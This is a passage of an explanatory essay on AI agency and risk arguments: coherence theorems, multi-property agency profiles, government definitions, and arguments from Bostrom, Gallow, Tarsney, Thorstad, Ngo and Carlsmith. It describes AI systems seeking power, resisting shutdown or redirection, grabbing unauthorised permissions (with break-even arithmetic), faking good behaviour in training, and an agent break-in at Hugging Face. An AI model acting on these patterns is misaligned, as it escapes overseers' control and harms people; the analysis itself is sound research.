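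The circular agent cannot escape so easily. At its third swap, the policy would require it to refuse A with 7 units because it gave up A with 10, but it prefers A with 7 units to what it is holding. Thornley's policy therefore protects agents with gaps in their preferences, but the original money pump still costs the circular agent as much as before. He has shown that an agent can avoid exploitation without being an expected utility maximiser, which is enough to defeat line 1 as a general claim.

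One critic in the discussion of *There are no coherence theorems* replied that Thornley defines "coherence theorem" too narrowly. The critic's looser definition covers any result showing that an agent which avoids a certain kind of self-defeating behaviour has a certain kind of consistency, and some theorems meet it. Another critic, on the Effective Altruism Forum, thought Thornley needed a stronger case against completeness and against other ways of setting up the money pump. The first objection is mostly about terminology. The second raises the question that matters for AI, which is whether capable systems will have preferential gaps. The existence or absence of a coherence theorem cannot settle that question.

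### Pressure toward coherence

Grace, who works on AI forecasting, accepts Shah's construction but disputes its importance. She thinks coherence matters because it makes some behaviour more likely, even if it doesn't rule any out.

Her argument depends on what goes on inside the agent. She describes two parked cars, each holding a couple. One couple is happy to sit and talk. In the other car, one person wants to climb a mountain, the other wants to swim in the sea, and neither will give way. The cars look the same from outside, but the second will probably drive off once the couple settle their dispute. Similarly, an observer can always invent a utility function that makes a system look consistent, but a system whose actual preferences conflict will still have a reason to change.

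She also gives an example much closer to a product. An assistant buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week, then upgrades to one with morning classes for $7, and finally takes a $1 discount for going only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 a week for less than the original $5 membership offered. The assistant probably cares about both money and the quality of the membership but weighed them differently each time, which would give both it and its owner a reason to fix the inconsistency. It may also have wanted exactly that sequence of purchases.

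Grace expects such repairs to make systems more goal-directed, and expects few of them to produce a twitching robot. An agent that will trade anywhere from ten to fifteen blue balls for a red one is more likely to settle on twelve than to come to prefer one particular series of trades. It will then have much the same preferences as before and waste less in satisfying them.

The same pressure toward consistency can act on an agent in three ways. The agent may reform itself, the people or processes that produce it may select for consistency, or consistent agents may outcompete the others. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), written primarily by Grace, gives four conditions for self-reform. The agent must be able to detect the conflict in its preferences, and it must stand to lose enough to make the problem a priority. It must then respond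 by becoming more consistent, though it could equally conclude that losing money is fine because every swap was good. It must also be able to change its own preferences.

A coding agent does badly on the last condition, since the basic loop doesn't change the model's parameters. Developers can change them, so selection in training is a more plausible route for today's products. Yudkowsky has defended the coherence argument on these grounds. If training grades an AI by outcomes, it will penalise strategies that run in circles, and equally a strange preference for running in circles. This seems right as far as it goes. It is an argument about a particular kind of training, which Shah said the case would need. It applies much less to imitation than to the second phase that worried Salib and his co-author.

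Nobody knows how strong the pressure toward coherence is. Grace points out that it hasn't made people coherent in hundreds of thousands of years, and AI Impacts allows that it may often be too weak to matter. In their exchange over her post, Shah and Grace largely agreed that it might make a weakly goal-directed system strongly goal-directed, but that a separate argument is needed to show that an intelligent system would have goals at all. Shah doubted that one could accurately describe GPT-3, a language model from 2020, as caring about anything. How consistently current models act has to be tested by experiment.

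### Systems nobody has built yet

Defenders of the classical arguments also reply to Salib and his co-author that the arguments were never about today's models. One forum contributor compared current models to the computer-controlled enemies in a shooting game. Those are AI systems too, but their harmlessness is no evidence about a machine that could reshape the world as people do, only better. AI companies say they want to build such a machine. On this view, present models are by-products of the attempt, and if they turn out to be mild, that only means the companies haven't succeeded yet.

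Byrnes holds a detailed version of this view. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, he predicts that artificial superintelligence will lie, cheat and steal whenever that serves it, and won't care whether anyone lives, unless somebody invents a way to prevent this. He imagines an optimist objecting that all the evidence from humans and language models points the other way, but he stands by the prediction. In a comment on the post's Alignment Forum page, a defender of the post gives a reason to set language models aside. People, individually and together, keep learning without a fixed end point, and over centuries this produced civilisation. The commenter argues that language models have no equivalent ability, and that any system able to match that record would either start with ruthless consequentialism or develop it along the way.

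The defence is logically sound. Evidence from a model that forgets everything when its session ends can't refute a claim about systems that learn continuously for years, and anyone who thinks it can is making the same mistake as the reassured reader.

But this defence makes the claim hard to test, because no present system can count against it. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain that *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* relies on vague theory, parables and analogies where readers would expect evidence. *jdp reviews IABIED* calls some arguments from Yudkowsky's circle "almost unfalsifiable" and says those thinkers bet on a huge space of possible minds that doesn't exist in practice.

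The forum contributor said the picture would change if someone explained how a system could be generally intelligent and able to steer the world without being the kind of agent the risk arguments describe. That would take a theoretical argument, and the contributor suspected that nobody could provide one. It is harder to name an observation that would change the picture, and the answer depends on which missing property is supposed to make future systems dangerous.

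If the property is open-ended learning, the relevant evidence would be a system that learned on the job for months, did original research, and still let people redirect it. This test is clear, but running it requires building the kind of system Byrnes fears. If the property is heavy training on results, evidence will come sooner, because developers are already doing more of that training. Models that receive much more of it should become harder to redirect, and if they don't, the prediction has failed. Byrnes's interviewer had this sort of evidence in mind, having found that Claude Code had become surprisingly capable while staying friendly and open to correction.

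Whatever rule defenders of the classical arguments choose, they must apply it to evidence on both sides. Yudkowsky has cited the break-in at the AI company Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents carried out in July 2026, as a case of training on outcomes producing systems that pursue those outcomes effectively. He may be right, but anyone who counts the break-in as support for the classical arguments must also count the far more numerous sessions in which an agent did its job and stopped. Excluding those sessions because they involve only language models would mean excluding the break-in too.

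## The view that agency is several properties, each a matter of degree

People who disagree about whether language models are agents often have different properties in mind. Xing and colleagues look for goals and learning that come from inside the system, while Soares looks for the ability to get back on course after a setback. Several researchers therefore propose replacing the yes-or-no question with a profile that rates each property separately, as Ngo did with six traits.

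Bent (2025), in *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*, compares two papers from the same AI conference that both have "agent" in the title. One connects several language models in a hierarchy to make medical decisions. The other uses reinforcement learning to train systems that play hide and seek and look for treasure. Their methods have very little in common. Bent adds that benchmarks for agents test whatever their makers assumed an agent to be, so scores from two benchmarks may not measure the same thing.

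### Three sets of scales

The computer scientist Joyce Chai and the philosopher Peter Railton picture each agent as a point in a space with many dimensions. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, a working paper they updated in July 2026, start with seven capacities:

1. **Representation.** The system detects features of its environment, its own state and the behaviours open to it.
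2. **Goal-directedness.** It has or acquires goals, and spends energy or thought on them.
3. **Expectation.** It assigns an expected value to each available behaviour.
4. **Decision-making.** It picks a behaviour by that value, or by some other criterion, and starts it.
5. **Planning and self-monitoring.** It forms and carries out sequences of actions over time.
6. **Learning.** It notices when results differ from what it expected, and revises its expectations.
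7. **Autonomy.** It does all of this more or less without outside control.

A sponge larva has the properties of agency only to a low degree. It can't plan, but it swims toward light, dodges immediate threats and finds a place to settle on a reef. A smart robot vacuum learns a map of the room by moving around it, and turns itself on or off as the dust level changes. Chai and Railton accept calling both agents, provided people remember how limited these agents are. A grain of sand drifting in the current might follow the same path as the larva, but its movement isn't organised around any task.

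In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), Atoosa Kasirzadeh of Carnegie Mellon University and Iason Gabriel of Google DeepMind rate AI systems from 0 to 5 on four dimensions, including autonomy, goal complexity and generality. They designed the scales to help regulators. The autonomy scale, adapted from the levels engineers use for self-driving cars, runs from a system that can act only as its principal (the person or group directing it) dictates to one that performs every task without oversight. Goal complexity runs from having no goal to generating new goals without limit, and generality runs from no ability at all to the ability to handle every kind of human cognitive task.

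Their fourth dimension, efficacy, combines an agent's power over its environment with how much that environment matters. A system that only observes scores 0. Otherwise the score works like a sum of 1, 2 or 3 points for the agent's impact and 0, 1 or 2 points for its environment. The environment adds 0 if it is simulated, 1 if the agent reaches the world only through people, and 2 if the agent acts physically. A program with complete control of a simulated world and a robot with a slight effect on the real one therefore both score 3, although a regulator would treat them very differently.

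Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give Waymo's self-driving car a 4 for autonomy, efficacy and goal complexity, but only a 2 for generality. They give Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic, a 4 for goal complexity and a 3 for the other three properties when it has tools. Neither is simply more of an agent than the other, because the car scores higher on autonomy and efficacy but lower on generality. The scores apply to a particular deployment, and the same model can score differently when a developer gives it new tools or memory.

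Bent combines minimum requirements with scales. To count as an agent, a system must have a lasting, measurable effect on its environment, pursue goals through several planned steps, and keep track of the state of its environment. Bent then rates qualifying systems as threshold, intermediate or advanced on environmental interaction, goal-directed behaviour, temporal coherence, learning and adaptation, and autonomy. Temporal coherence means using memory to operate consistently over time. Bent rates an ordinary robot vacuum as intermediate on it because the vacuum stores its map and cleaning history. The coding agent that fixed auth.ts would rate lower than the vacuum on temporal coherence unless somebody saved notes for it.

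The threshold brings back some of the problems the scales were meant to remove. Bent says that awareness of the environment should persist "between interactions". If an interaction is one tool call, the coding agent passes, but if it is a whole session, the basic loop fails. Bent also requires goals that adapt to the environment, not fixed optimisation targets. Read literally, this requirement would mean that Bostrom's paperclip maximiser is not an agent, because its target never changes. Bent probably didn't intend that, since one of the examples is an inventory system that keeps its core goal and adapts how it pursues it. But a regulator who copied the wording might leave out the system that writers on AI risk worry about most.

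### What the scales leave out

The risk sense of "agent" depends heavily on whether a system's goal persists from one session to the next and whether the system resists attempts to redirect it. These three accounts together cover a lot, but they include almost nothing about either property.

| Property | Chai and Railton | Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | Bent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceiving the environment | Representation | Part of efficacy | Environmental interaction |
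| Choosing and pursuing goals | Goal-directedness, expectation, decision-making, planning | Goal complexity | Goal-directed behaviour |
| Changing the environment | No separate scale | Efficacy | Environmental interaction |
| Learning from results | Learning | No separate scale | Learning and adaptation |
| Working without supervision | Autonomy | Autonomy | Autonomy |
| Range of tasks | No separate scale | Generality | No separate scale |
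| Memory over time | No separate scale | Part of goal complexity | Temporal coherence |
| **Keeping a goal across sessions** | No | No | Partly, through memory |
| **Resisting redirection** | No | No | No |

Temporal coherence gets only a "partly" because memory is just one way for a goal to last. An assigned goal can be saved in a file that the agent reads at the start of its next session, while a goal learned in training is stored in the model's parameters. A system with a learned goal could therefore score badly on temporal coherence and still pursue the same outcome in every session. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel remark that the limited memory of many language models severely restricts their pursuit of long-term goals, which is true of assigned goals but less reassuring about learned ones.

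Autonomy and resistance to being stopped are easy to confuse, but an agent can have either without the other. An agent whose manager never checks on it has a lot of autonomy but may still stop when she asks, while an agent under constant supervision may have very little autonomy and still try to get around a block. Chai and Railton discuss systems that form plans to prevent people from turning them off, but they treat this as a risk that agency creates and don't add a dimension for it. Anyone using one of these profiles to assess catastrophic risk will have to add both missing entries.

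### How official bodies define the word

Governments have to say what their guidance covers even while researchers disagree about what an agent is. On 22 January 2026 Singapore launched a framework for companies that deploy agents. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) presents it as the first of its kind. As quoted by Raji and Bashir (2026) in *Towards Agentic AI Governance*, the framework defines agentic AI systems as ones that "can plan across multiple steps to achieve specified objectives, using AI agents", but states that "there is no consensus on what defines an agent". It instead lists common features: agents usually plan and act with some independence, over several steps, to achieve a goal that the user defined.

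Like the companies' own definitions, this one leaves open whether the model has any goal besides the assigned one. The practical advice depends much less on the definition. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, developed by the Singapore agency IMDA, starts with choosing suitable uses and setting an agent's limits and permissions, then turns to human accountability, all of which are sensible for any software that acts for people.

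Two weeks earlier, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked companies and researchers for advice on securing agents. Its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) describes agent systems as "capable of taking autonomous actions that impact real-world systems". That phrase alone also fits a thermostat. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI, 2026) explains the request and adds that such systems pursue specific goals "without constant human intervention".

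The American request is partly about hijacking, in which an outsider takes control of an agent. Security officials therefore worry that agents are too easy to redirect, while writers on AI risk worry that they will be too hard to redirect. The same product could have both problems. A useful entry for redirection would have to specify who is trying to redirect the agent, because the operator should be able to and an attacker should not.

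When Raji and Bashir wrote, neither the European Union nor the United States had a governance framework specifically for agentic AI. NIST has since promised guidelines as part of an AI Agent Standards Initiative, whose research covers the security and identity of agents.

### A claim about customer service, rewritten

Suppose a broadband company announces that "AI agents now run our customer service". It could instead answer five questions:

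- **Who sets the goal?** Managers wrote the standing instructions, which tell the model to settle billing complaints under the company's refund policy. Each customer supplies the complaint.
- **For how long?** One conversation. The software saves a note on the account, and the model reads it if the customer comes back.
- **With which permissions?** The model can read bills and refund up to $50. It can't close accounts.
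- **How often does a person intervene?** An employee approves every larger refund, and reads one conversation in fifty afterwards.
- **What happens when somebody withdraws the goal?** Nobody has tried it.

The company can get the first four answers from its settings and its staff, and they show that "run" was an overstatement. They also show an ordinary business risk. The $50 limit applies to each conversation, so a mistake that the model repeats in 10,000 conversations could cost $500,000, and reading one in fifty conversations afterwards won't prevent that loss.

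Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scales would capture some of this, but a refund doesn't fit their types of environment very well. A refund isn't simulated, it doesn't go through a human intermediary, and the agent doesn't touch any physical object. Much of what today's products do fits poorly for the same reasons.

The fifth answer requires an experiment. A manager could replace the agent's instructions halfway through a complaint, telling it to leave all refunds to staff. If it hands the case over, it has dropped the assigned goal. If it finds another way to give the customer $50, such as a credit on the next bill, it has either misread the new instruction or is still pursuing the old goal. The company would learn more by running fresh sessions whose prompts don't mention refunds. An agent that kept trying to give money away in those sessions might well have a goal of its own.

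### Do the properties come as a package?

A list of separate levels may hide how the properties work together. Chai and Railton say that their seven capacities form a connected "functional kind", meaning that the capacities together let a system pursue a goal over time as circumstances change. Some of the connections hold by definition. Expectation combines representation with goal-directedness, so a system can't have expectation without representation, and autonomy is the independent exercise of the other six capacities. Bent describes looser connections, as when better memory helps a system learn, or better learning lets it handle more complex goals.

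*Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* goes further and argues that current agents are new because they combine properties that earlier systems had separately. Long-running services have always persisted, background programs act without prompting, planning software pursues objectives, and distributed systems operate in open settings. Current agents do all four in one general-purpose system. They also choose their own steps, which is how Anthropic distinguishes agents from workflows. By contrast, a program that manages a group of servers may act on its own all day, but it only applies known corrections when the servers depart from a specified state.

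If the properties do develop together, a low score on one of them isn't very reassuring. Soares would expect an agent that gives in easily to new instructions to do so less easily as its planning improves, whereas a company might assume that this behavior would stay the same.

But testing whether Soares is right requires measuring planning and resistance separately to see whether they rise together. Calling a system an agent and inferring the rest assumes that they do. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's examples suggest that at least some properties don't always rise together, since the self-driving car has more autonomy than Claude 3.5 Sonnet but less generality. That is weak evidence, because it rests on two researchers' judgement of a few systems, and Soares was not talking about either of those properties. His objection does show that a profile can go out of date all at once. A change to one property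 is therefore a reason to check the others again, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel recommend regular reappraisal for each deployment.

### Is agency a natural kind?

A more basic objection is that the concept of agency may work well for people but mislead when applied to AI. SJ argues on LessWrong that agency is not a natural kind. Natural kinds are categories that reflect how the world is and not just what interests us. Gold is a standard example, while "weed" doesn't qualify because it depends on what gardeners want.

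SJ bases this view on the philosopher Derek Parfit's account of personal identity. Parfit held that whether somebody is the same person over time consists in more particular facts, with no deep further fact beyond them. "Same person" is a useful summary of those facts in ordinary cases but not in strange ones. SJ thinks "agent" similarly summarises facts about how a system makes decisions and acts on them. The word is useful for people because we can ask what we would do in their place. A language model may be too unlike us for that, since its behaviour mixes the tendencies of the underlying text predictor with those of whatever character it is simulating.

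SJ warns that people who treat agents as a fundamental type of thing also assume an ideal agent, usually one that maximises expected utility, and expect every agent to develop toward it. All the agents we know, including ourselves, then look like imperfect copies of that ideal.

Several commenters defended the concept. One pointed out that in the philosopher W. V. Quine's view, a category can count as a natural kind because it is useful in science, and that agency is as useful as many categories in biology. Another argued that agency is a fairly natural concept because evolution and reinforcement learning both produce it, even though real agents are loose bundles of habits rather than maximisers. SJ largely accepted this, and conceded that "natural kind" is probably not a natural kind either. A third commenter noted that "agent" has several technical meanings and that "Agents₁ can be agents₂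 without being agents₃", which is similar to the argument for profiles.

A profile avoids much of SJ's objection because most of its entries describe behaviour. The broadband company doesn't have to decide whether its software is really an agent to find out what the software does after a manager withdraws the goal. The profile still uses the word "goal", but another commenter considered goals a very useful way to think about how autonomous systems might go wrong.

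SJ replied with a story about the physicist Leo Szilard, who told workers on the Manhattan Project to treat enriched uranium like a mule that was trying to kick them. This kept them careful and did no harm, because uranium behaves the same way however people describe it, but an AI might not. If developers describe their systems as relentlessly pursuing goals, the description may get into the training data or influence how they train the next model, and so help make later models fit it. SJ offers no evidence that this has happened, but researchers could look for the effect by training similar models on text that describes AI in different ways.

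## What each argument for catastrophic risk needs from an agent

A profile of separate properties helps someone judge risk only if they know which properties matter, and that depends on the argument. Six arguments for catastrophic risk come up often. Some apply only to a system with most of the traits in the risk sense of "agent". Others would apply to the coding agent that fixed auth.ts if it had much greater ability or much wider permissions.

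### Bostrom's argument from instrumental convergence

Bostrom used orthogonality and instrumental convergence to argue that catastrophe is the default result of building a superintelligent machine. The philosopher Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, notes that Bostrom never formulated the argument carefully and hedged most of its parts. In outline:

1. A machine could be far more intelligent than people and have almost any final goal, so we shouldn't expect its goal to resemble ours.
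2. Whatever its final goal, the machine would probably do better if it survived, kept that goal, improved itself and acquired resources.
3. So the machine will probably pursue these things, even at our expense.
4. A machine that intelligent would probably succeed.

The goal can seem harmless. In one of Bostrom's examples, a machine's only goal is to calculate the digits of pi. It could calculate more digits with more computers, people might interfere, and their bodies contain matter it could use.

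Line 2 requires a goal that extra resources would keep helping to achieve, and line 3 requires planning and enough strategic awareness to recognize this. The goal could be an instruction somebody typed, such as "calculate pi", and need not come from training. Resistance to redirection is a prediction of the argument rather than an assumption, because a machine that stops calculating when asked will produce fewer digits. If today's agents accept new instructions, that is some evidence against line 3 for systems like them, but it doesn't contradict line 1 or line 2.

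### Useful to have, but not always worth pursuing

Gallow objects to the step from line 2 to line 3. Being a billionaire might help him achieve his ends, but he is unlikely to try to become one, because it would take too much of his time and he might well fail. Whether something is worth pursuing depends on what the attempt requires, how likely it is to succeed and what one could do instead. He imagines a machine whose only goal is to fetch somebody a quart of milk as soon as possible. If it stopped to hoard resources, the milk would arrive later.

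A defender might reply that such drawbacks would be small for a superintelligence. Gallow answers that a drawback is something the agent doesn't want, so calling the drawbacks small assumes something about the agent's goals, which we can't predict according to line 1. This answer is only partly convincing, because delay and failure are bad for a great many goals, and a more capable machine would presumably finish sooner and fail less often.

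He then checks line 3 mathematically by imagining a superintelligent agent, Sia, with random desires. Each way the world could go gets a randomly drawn score. The scores all have the same expected value, and knowing one doesn't help predict the others. Sia chooses the action with the highest expected score. If Sia makes only one choice, between two actions, it is as likely to prefer one as the other, even if one is to seize every computer on Earth and the other is to leave them alone. The scores can also depend on how Sia gets a result, so a Sia that loved calculating pi might prefer not to interrupt its work to destroy humanity.

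With more options, or with several decisions in a row, Gallow does find three biases:

- **Leaving less to chance.** The value of a risky action is an average over many outcomes, and averages of random scores tend to fall near the middle. An action with one certain outcome keeps that outcome's full score, so it is more often the best action available (and more often the worst).
- **Keeping its desires.** Suppose Sia can keep its desires and then choose prize A or prize B, or change its desires in a way that will make it choose A. That gives three possible results, and Sia keeps its desires in two of them. If each result is equally likely to be its favourite, Sia will keep its desires two times in three.
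- **Having more choices later.** Suppose Sia can take today's prize or wait for any of nine others. If every prize is equally likely to be its favourite, it will wait nine times in ten.

None of these is a bias toward power, or even toward survival. Gallow imagines a choice between a safe option that ends the game and a round of Russian roulette, after which survivors face the same choice again. A Sia that sticks to its plans is much more likely to play than to take the safe option, because more of its possible plans begin with playing. He also warns against confusing "more likely" with "likely". Someone picking a number up to a billion is more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but will probably pick neither.

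Gallow's results depend on the assumption that a machine's desires are random, which he grants to Bostrom for the sake of argument. He thinks a system trained for a task is more likely to want to do that task than to want any other particular thing. So he has shown that ignorance of a machine's goals is a poor reason to expect catastrophe, but not that the goals training produces are safe.

### The attraction of near-absolute power

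The best reply is to define power more carefully. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) defines an agent as more powerful when it can bring about a wider range of probability distributions over outcomes. Suppose position A allows everything position B allows, and more. An agent in A can always do what it would have done in B, so it never does worse, and for some goals it does better.

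If the extra options would help with 40 percent of possible goals, and the agent tosses a coin whenever they wouldn't, it will choose A 70 percent of the time. Money or computing power might add useful options whatever the agent's goal. It would then almost certainly choose A, and would accept at least a small risk to get there.

This is compatible with Gallow's result about single choices, because Tarsney's agent still has decisions to make after it reaches its new position. Tarsney assumes that only final outcomes matter to the agent, which rules out a dislike of power-seeking itself. He admits this, but thinks that if we know nothing about an agent, such a dislike is no more likely than an attraction to power.

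Tarsney also accepts that real choices nearly always involve trade-offs. If A and B each allow something the other doesn't, the agent's choice depends on its goals. An agent that is content with most outcomes will want protection against the few it hates, while one that is hard to please will want the ability to bring about the few it likes, so no general ranking of positions by power can predict what both will do.

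These trade-offs matter much less to an agent with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, the ability to bring about nearly any outcome almost for certain. Such power is attractive for nearly every goal, unless the agent already expects to do very well without it or would have to give up a great deal to seek it. In a world where even the strongest have rivals and bids for power often fail, instrumental convergence may be little help in predicting what an agent will do. Tarsney therefore keeps a version of line 3 that applies mainly to machines capable of taking over and gives no reason to expect a bid for power from today's coding agents.

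### Wanting power and wanting enough of it

Someone can accept that AI systems will want some power but doubt that they will want enough to cause a catastrophe. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) says that the argument requires a much stronger claim than Bostrom's. This stronger claim, which he calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, is that many intelligent agents would probably pursue the same means so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. For example, Thorstad strongly wants to receive his salary every month, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about countries. A state that seeks power may still care somewhat about the welfare of foreigners, and so not want to destroy every rival.

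Mathematicians have tried to prove that agents will tend to seek power. Alex Turner and colleagues published the best-known theorem in 2021. In their model, an agent moves between states that carry rewards, and being switched off is a state it can never leave. For most ways of shuffling the rewards among the states, the agent does better by staying on, because it then has more states to choose from.

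Thorstad replaces the off state with Dreamland, a large network of states that an agent can wander around but never leave, doing something harmless in each, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that the agent will tend to go there rather than stay in the world. So either engineers could make an AI safe by telling it about Dreamland, or a sophisticated agent would see that Dreamland is much like being switched off. The second is far more plausible, so counting states is a poor guide to what an agent will do. *No instrumental convergence without AI psychology*, a post on the Alignment Forum, reaches the related conclusion that convergence depends on how an AI makes decisions.

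These objections make training the central issue. Thorstad's several values restrain him because one of them is concern for other people, and that concern is strong enough. A machine with a dozen values, none of them about people, would lack that restraint.

### When extra permissions are worth 2 hours

In *AGI safety from first principles*, Ngo limits the danger to goals large enough in scale to benefit from power. Some arithmetic shows why. Suppose an agent can spend 2 hours getting extra permissions, which will then save it 10 percent of its working time. If H hours of work remain, the permissions save 0.1 × H hours, so they pay only when

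0.1 × H > 2, or H > 20.

With 4 hours of work left, the permissions save 24 minutes, and the agent finishes 1 hour and 36 minutes later than without them. With 200 hours left, they save 20 hours, and it finishes 18 hours sooner. The break-even point is the time spent getting the permissions divided by the fraction of time they save. Accounting for Gallow's point about failure raises the break-even point. If only half of all attempts succeed, the expected saving is 5 percent, and the agent needs more than 40 hours of work left for an attempt to save time on average.

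The example also shows why Tarsney's simplest result rarely applies to real choices. If getting permissions took no time, the agent could still do everything it could do before, but when getting them takes 2 hours, it can no longer finish a 4-hour job in 4 hours. An agent that has only auth.ts to fix therefore has little reason to seek power, even if it plans brilliantly and cares about nothing else.

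However, the example omits a lot. If the permissions take only one minute to get, perhaps because a password is in a file the agent can already read, getting them saves time overall when more than 10 minutes of work remain. And if a job is impossible without them, an agent that cares only about finishing has a reason to get them however short the job is.

Many copies of the agent may be running at once. If 50 copies have 4 hours of work left each, one copy could spend 2 hours getting permissions for all of them and save 20 hours in total. It has a reason to do this only if its goal includes the other copies' work as well as its own. A manager might give the copies a shared goal by assigning them one large project, or training might have given the model a goal that every copy pursues. In the second case, H doesn't depend on the length of a session. A model with the same goal in every session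 could have thousands of hours of work ahead of it, even if each job took only five minutes.

In the arithmetic, permissions also matter only as a means. Ngo points out that a system might want power as a final goal, and could then seek influence without having many of his six traits. By contrast, an agent that cares what its operator wants would treat unauthorised access as undesirable, and might ask for permission instead.

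In Ngo's account of human history, our conquest of the world didn't require anybody to plan over centuries. Many individuals each extended their influence a little, by inventing a slightly better tool or exploring slightly further. This suggests that the need for a large-scale goal applies to a single agent that deliberately sets out to gain control. Many agents with modest goals might still end up with a lot of power between them.

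### Carlsmith's three conditions

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith wanted an argument that didn't depend on maximisers or on a sudden leap in AI ability. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, gives it six premises, each conditional on the ones before. By 2070:

1. People will be able to build, at a feasible cost, AI systems with advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness.
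2. They will have strong incentives to build and deploy such systems.
3. It will be much harder to build ones that never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to deploy.
4. Some deployed systems will seek power in unintended ways, and together do more than a trillion dollars of damage.
5. Some of this power-seeking will grow until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity.
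6. This will be an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

Carlsmith put the chance that all six premises are true at about 5 percent in 2021 and at more than 10 percent a year later. Someone can think each premise more likely than not and still arrive at a low figure, since six chances of 60 percent multiply to just under 5 percent.

A system has *advanced capability* if it outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that bring significant power today, such as scientific research, hacking, military strategy or persuasion, even if it can't do everything that people can. A system engages in *agentic planning* if it uses models of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. The board-game program AlphaGo plans in this sense, but a thermostat doesn't.

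A planner has *strategic awareness* if the models it plans with represent, with reasonable accuracy, the effects of gaining or keeping power over people and the real world. Such a planner could predict, roughly as well as a person, what would happen if it got more computing power or kept people from switching it off. AlphaGo lacks strategic awareness because its model covers only the Go board.

The requirement to use the knowledge matters for language models. A model that can write a good essay about coups knows a lot about power, but it may never use that knowledge when it plans a change to a login page. Carlsmith similarly says that writing an excellent business plan on request doesn't make a system an agentic planner unless it wrote the plan to promote its own objectives.

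His definition of agentic planning otherwise requires little. The system needn't plan all the time, and its objectives needn't be simple, long-term or the same in all circumstances. A system that has no objectives until it is given a task can still qualify. A good coding agent plausibly meets this definition already. It differs from the systems in premise 1 in how capable it is and whether it uses what it knows about power.

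Premise 4 is harder to satisfy than the definition suggests. A system with brief, modest objectives can count as a planner, but it would rarely have 20 hours of work ahead of it, so it would have little to gain from power. Carlsmith's argument therefore requires some systems to have objectives of a larger scale, but not every system, because premise 4 concerns the combined damage from all deployed systems in all the situations they meet.

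Carlsmith concentrates on power-seeking because people can usually contain other kinds of harm. Nuclear contamination is hard to clean up, but it isn't trying to spread. An AI system that doesn't seek power can do only as much harm as its existing power allows, and it won't resist when people take that power away. It is hard to see why people would fail to notice and correct the problem before it became existential. Anyone who predicts a catastrophe without power-seeking has to answer this objection.

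### Behaving well in training to protect a goal

A model could have a harmful goal and still pass every test, if it understood what the tests were for. The argument runs:

1. Training gives a model a goal of its own that reaches beyond the current session.
2. The model knows that it is in training, and that developers retrain models which behave badly.
3. It works out that behaving well now will protect its goal, and that it will have better opportunities after deployment.
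4. So it behaves well in training, and its developers deploy it.

Line 2 describes situational awareness. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) lists this as a precondition in its restatement of Carlsmith's argument, and defines it as a system knowing that it is an AI and whether it is in training or deployment. Situational awareness is narrower than strategic awareness, since a model could recognise a training exercise without knowing much about power in general.

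This argument requires more of the model than any other here. An agent whose only goal is to pass today's tests has no reason to try to influence how retraining changes it next week. A goal assigned in the prompt wouldn't normally give it a reason either, because retraining changes the parameters, not the prompt. Training sessions don't normally share a conversation, so the model would also have to decide to pretend afresh in each one, with no memory of the others. That is possible, since all the sessions run on much the same parameters, but a few in which the model didn't pretend might reveal the pretense.

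Line 3 also assumes that a rational agent will protect its goals. Gallow considers this the most plausible item on Bostrom's list, but *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (2025), by Helena Ward and Jen Semler, argues that rationality doesn't require this. An agent that abandons a goal no longer has it, so it isn't failing to take the means to any goal it has. For example, someone who loses interest in the piano isn't irrational to stop practising.

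This seems right about the agent after retraining. But before retraining, a model may predict that its successor will do less to achieve the model's current goal. If that goal is about what happens next year, this prediction looks like a reason to prevent the retraining. The objection therefore seems weakest for the far-reaching goals in line 1.

If the argument applies to a model, good behaviour in tests is weak evidence that the model is safe. Good behaviour is not evidence for the argument either, because a model with no hidden goal would pass the same tests. Researchers have to check the argument's conditions separately, by finding out whether the model knows when it is in training and whether it keeps any goal when the prompt changes.

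### Arguments that don't depend on a desire for power

**Overzealous pursuit of an assigned task** can do harm within one session. Thorstad quotes an example from Stuart Russell, co-author of the 1995 textbook, in which people ask a superintelligent system to cure cancer as quickly as possible. Within weeks it gives every living person tumours, because that is the fastest way to test millions of compounds. The system takes its assigned goal literally and ignores everything nobody thought to mention, but it has no goal of its own.

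Thorstad doubts that a capable language model would take the request this way. He told GPT-4o, an OpenAI model he describes as far from the best, to suppose it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible. When he asked whether it would consider giving everybody tumours, it refused and said that this would cause needless harm. The refusal is good evidence that the model understands the request, but weaker evidence of how it would act, because describing the right action in a chat is easier than choosing it hundreds of tool calls into a job, when the harmful shortcut is less obvious than in this example.

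Ordinary harm of this kind requires only some planning, an assigned task and permissions that somebody set too broadly. Russell's version also has to answer Carlsmith's objection, because people would try to stop the system as soon as they noticed the tumours. The system would have to act too fast for anybody to respond, or defeat their attempts to stop it. In the second case, the argument would be the same as Bostrom's, with curing cancer in place of calculating pi.

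**Misuse** requires even less of the system, because a person supplies the harmful goal, the long-term planning and the understanding of power. A chatbot that only answers questions might be enough for some purposes. An agent in the product sense can also do some of the work, such as repeatedly trying to break into computers while unattended. The outcome depends mainly on what Carlsmith calls advanced capability and on who has access to it.

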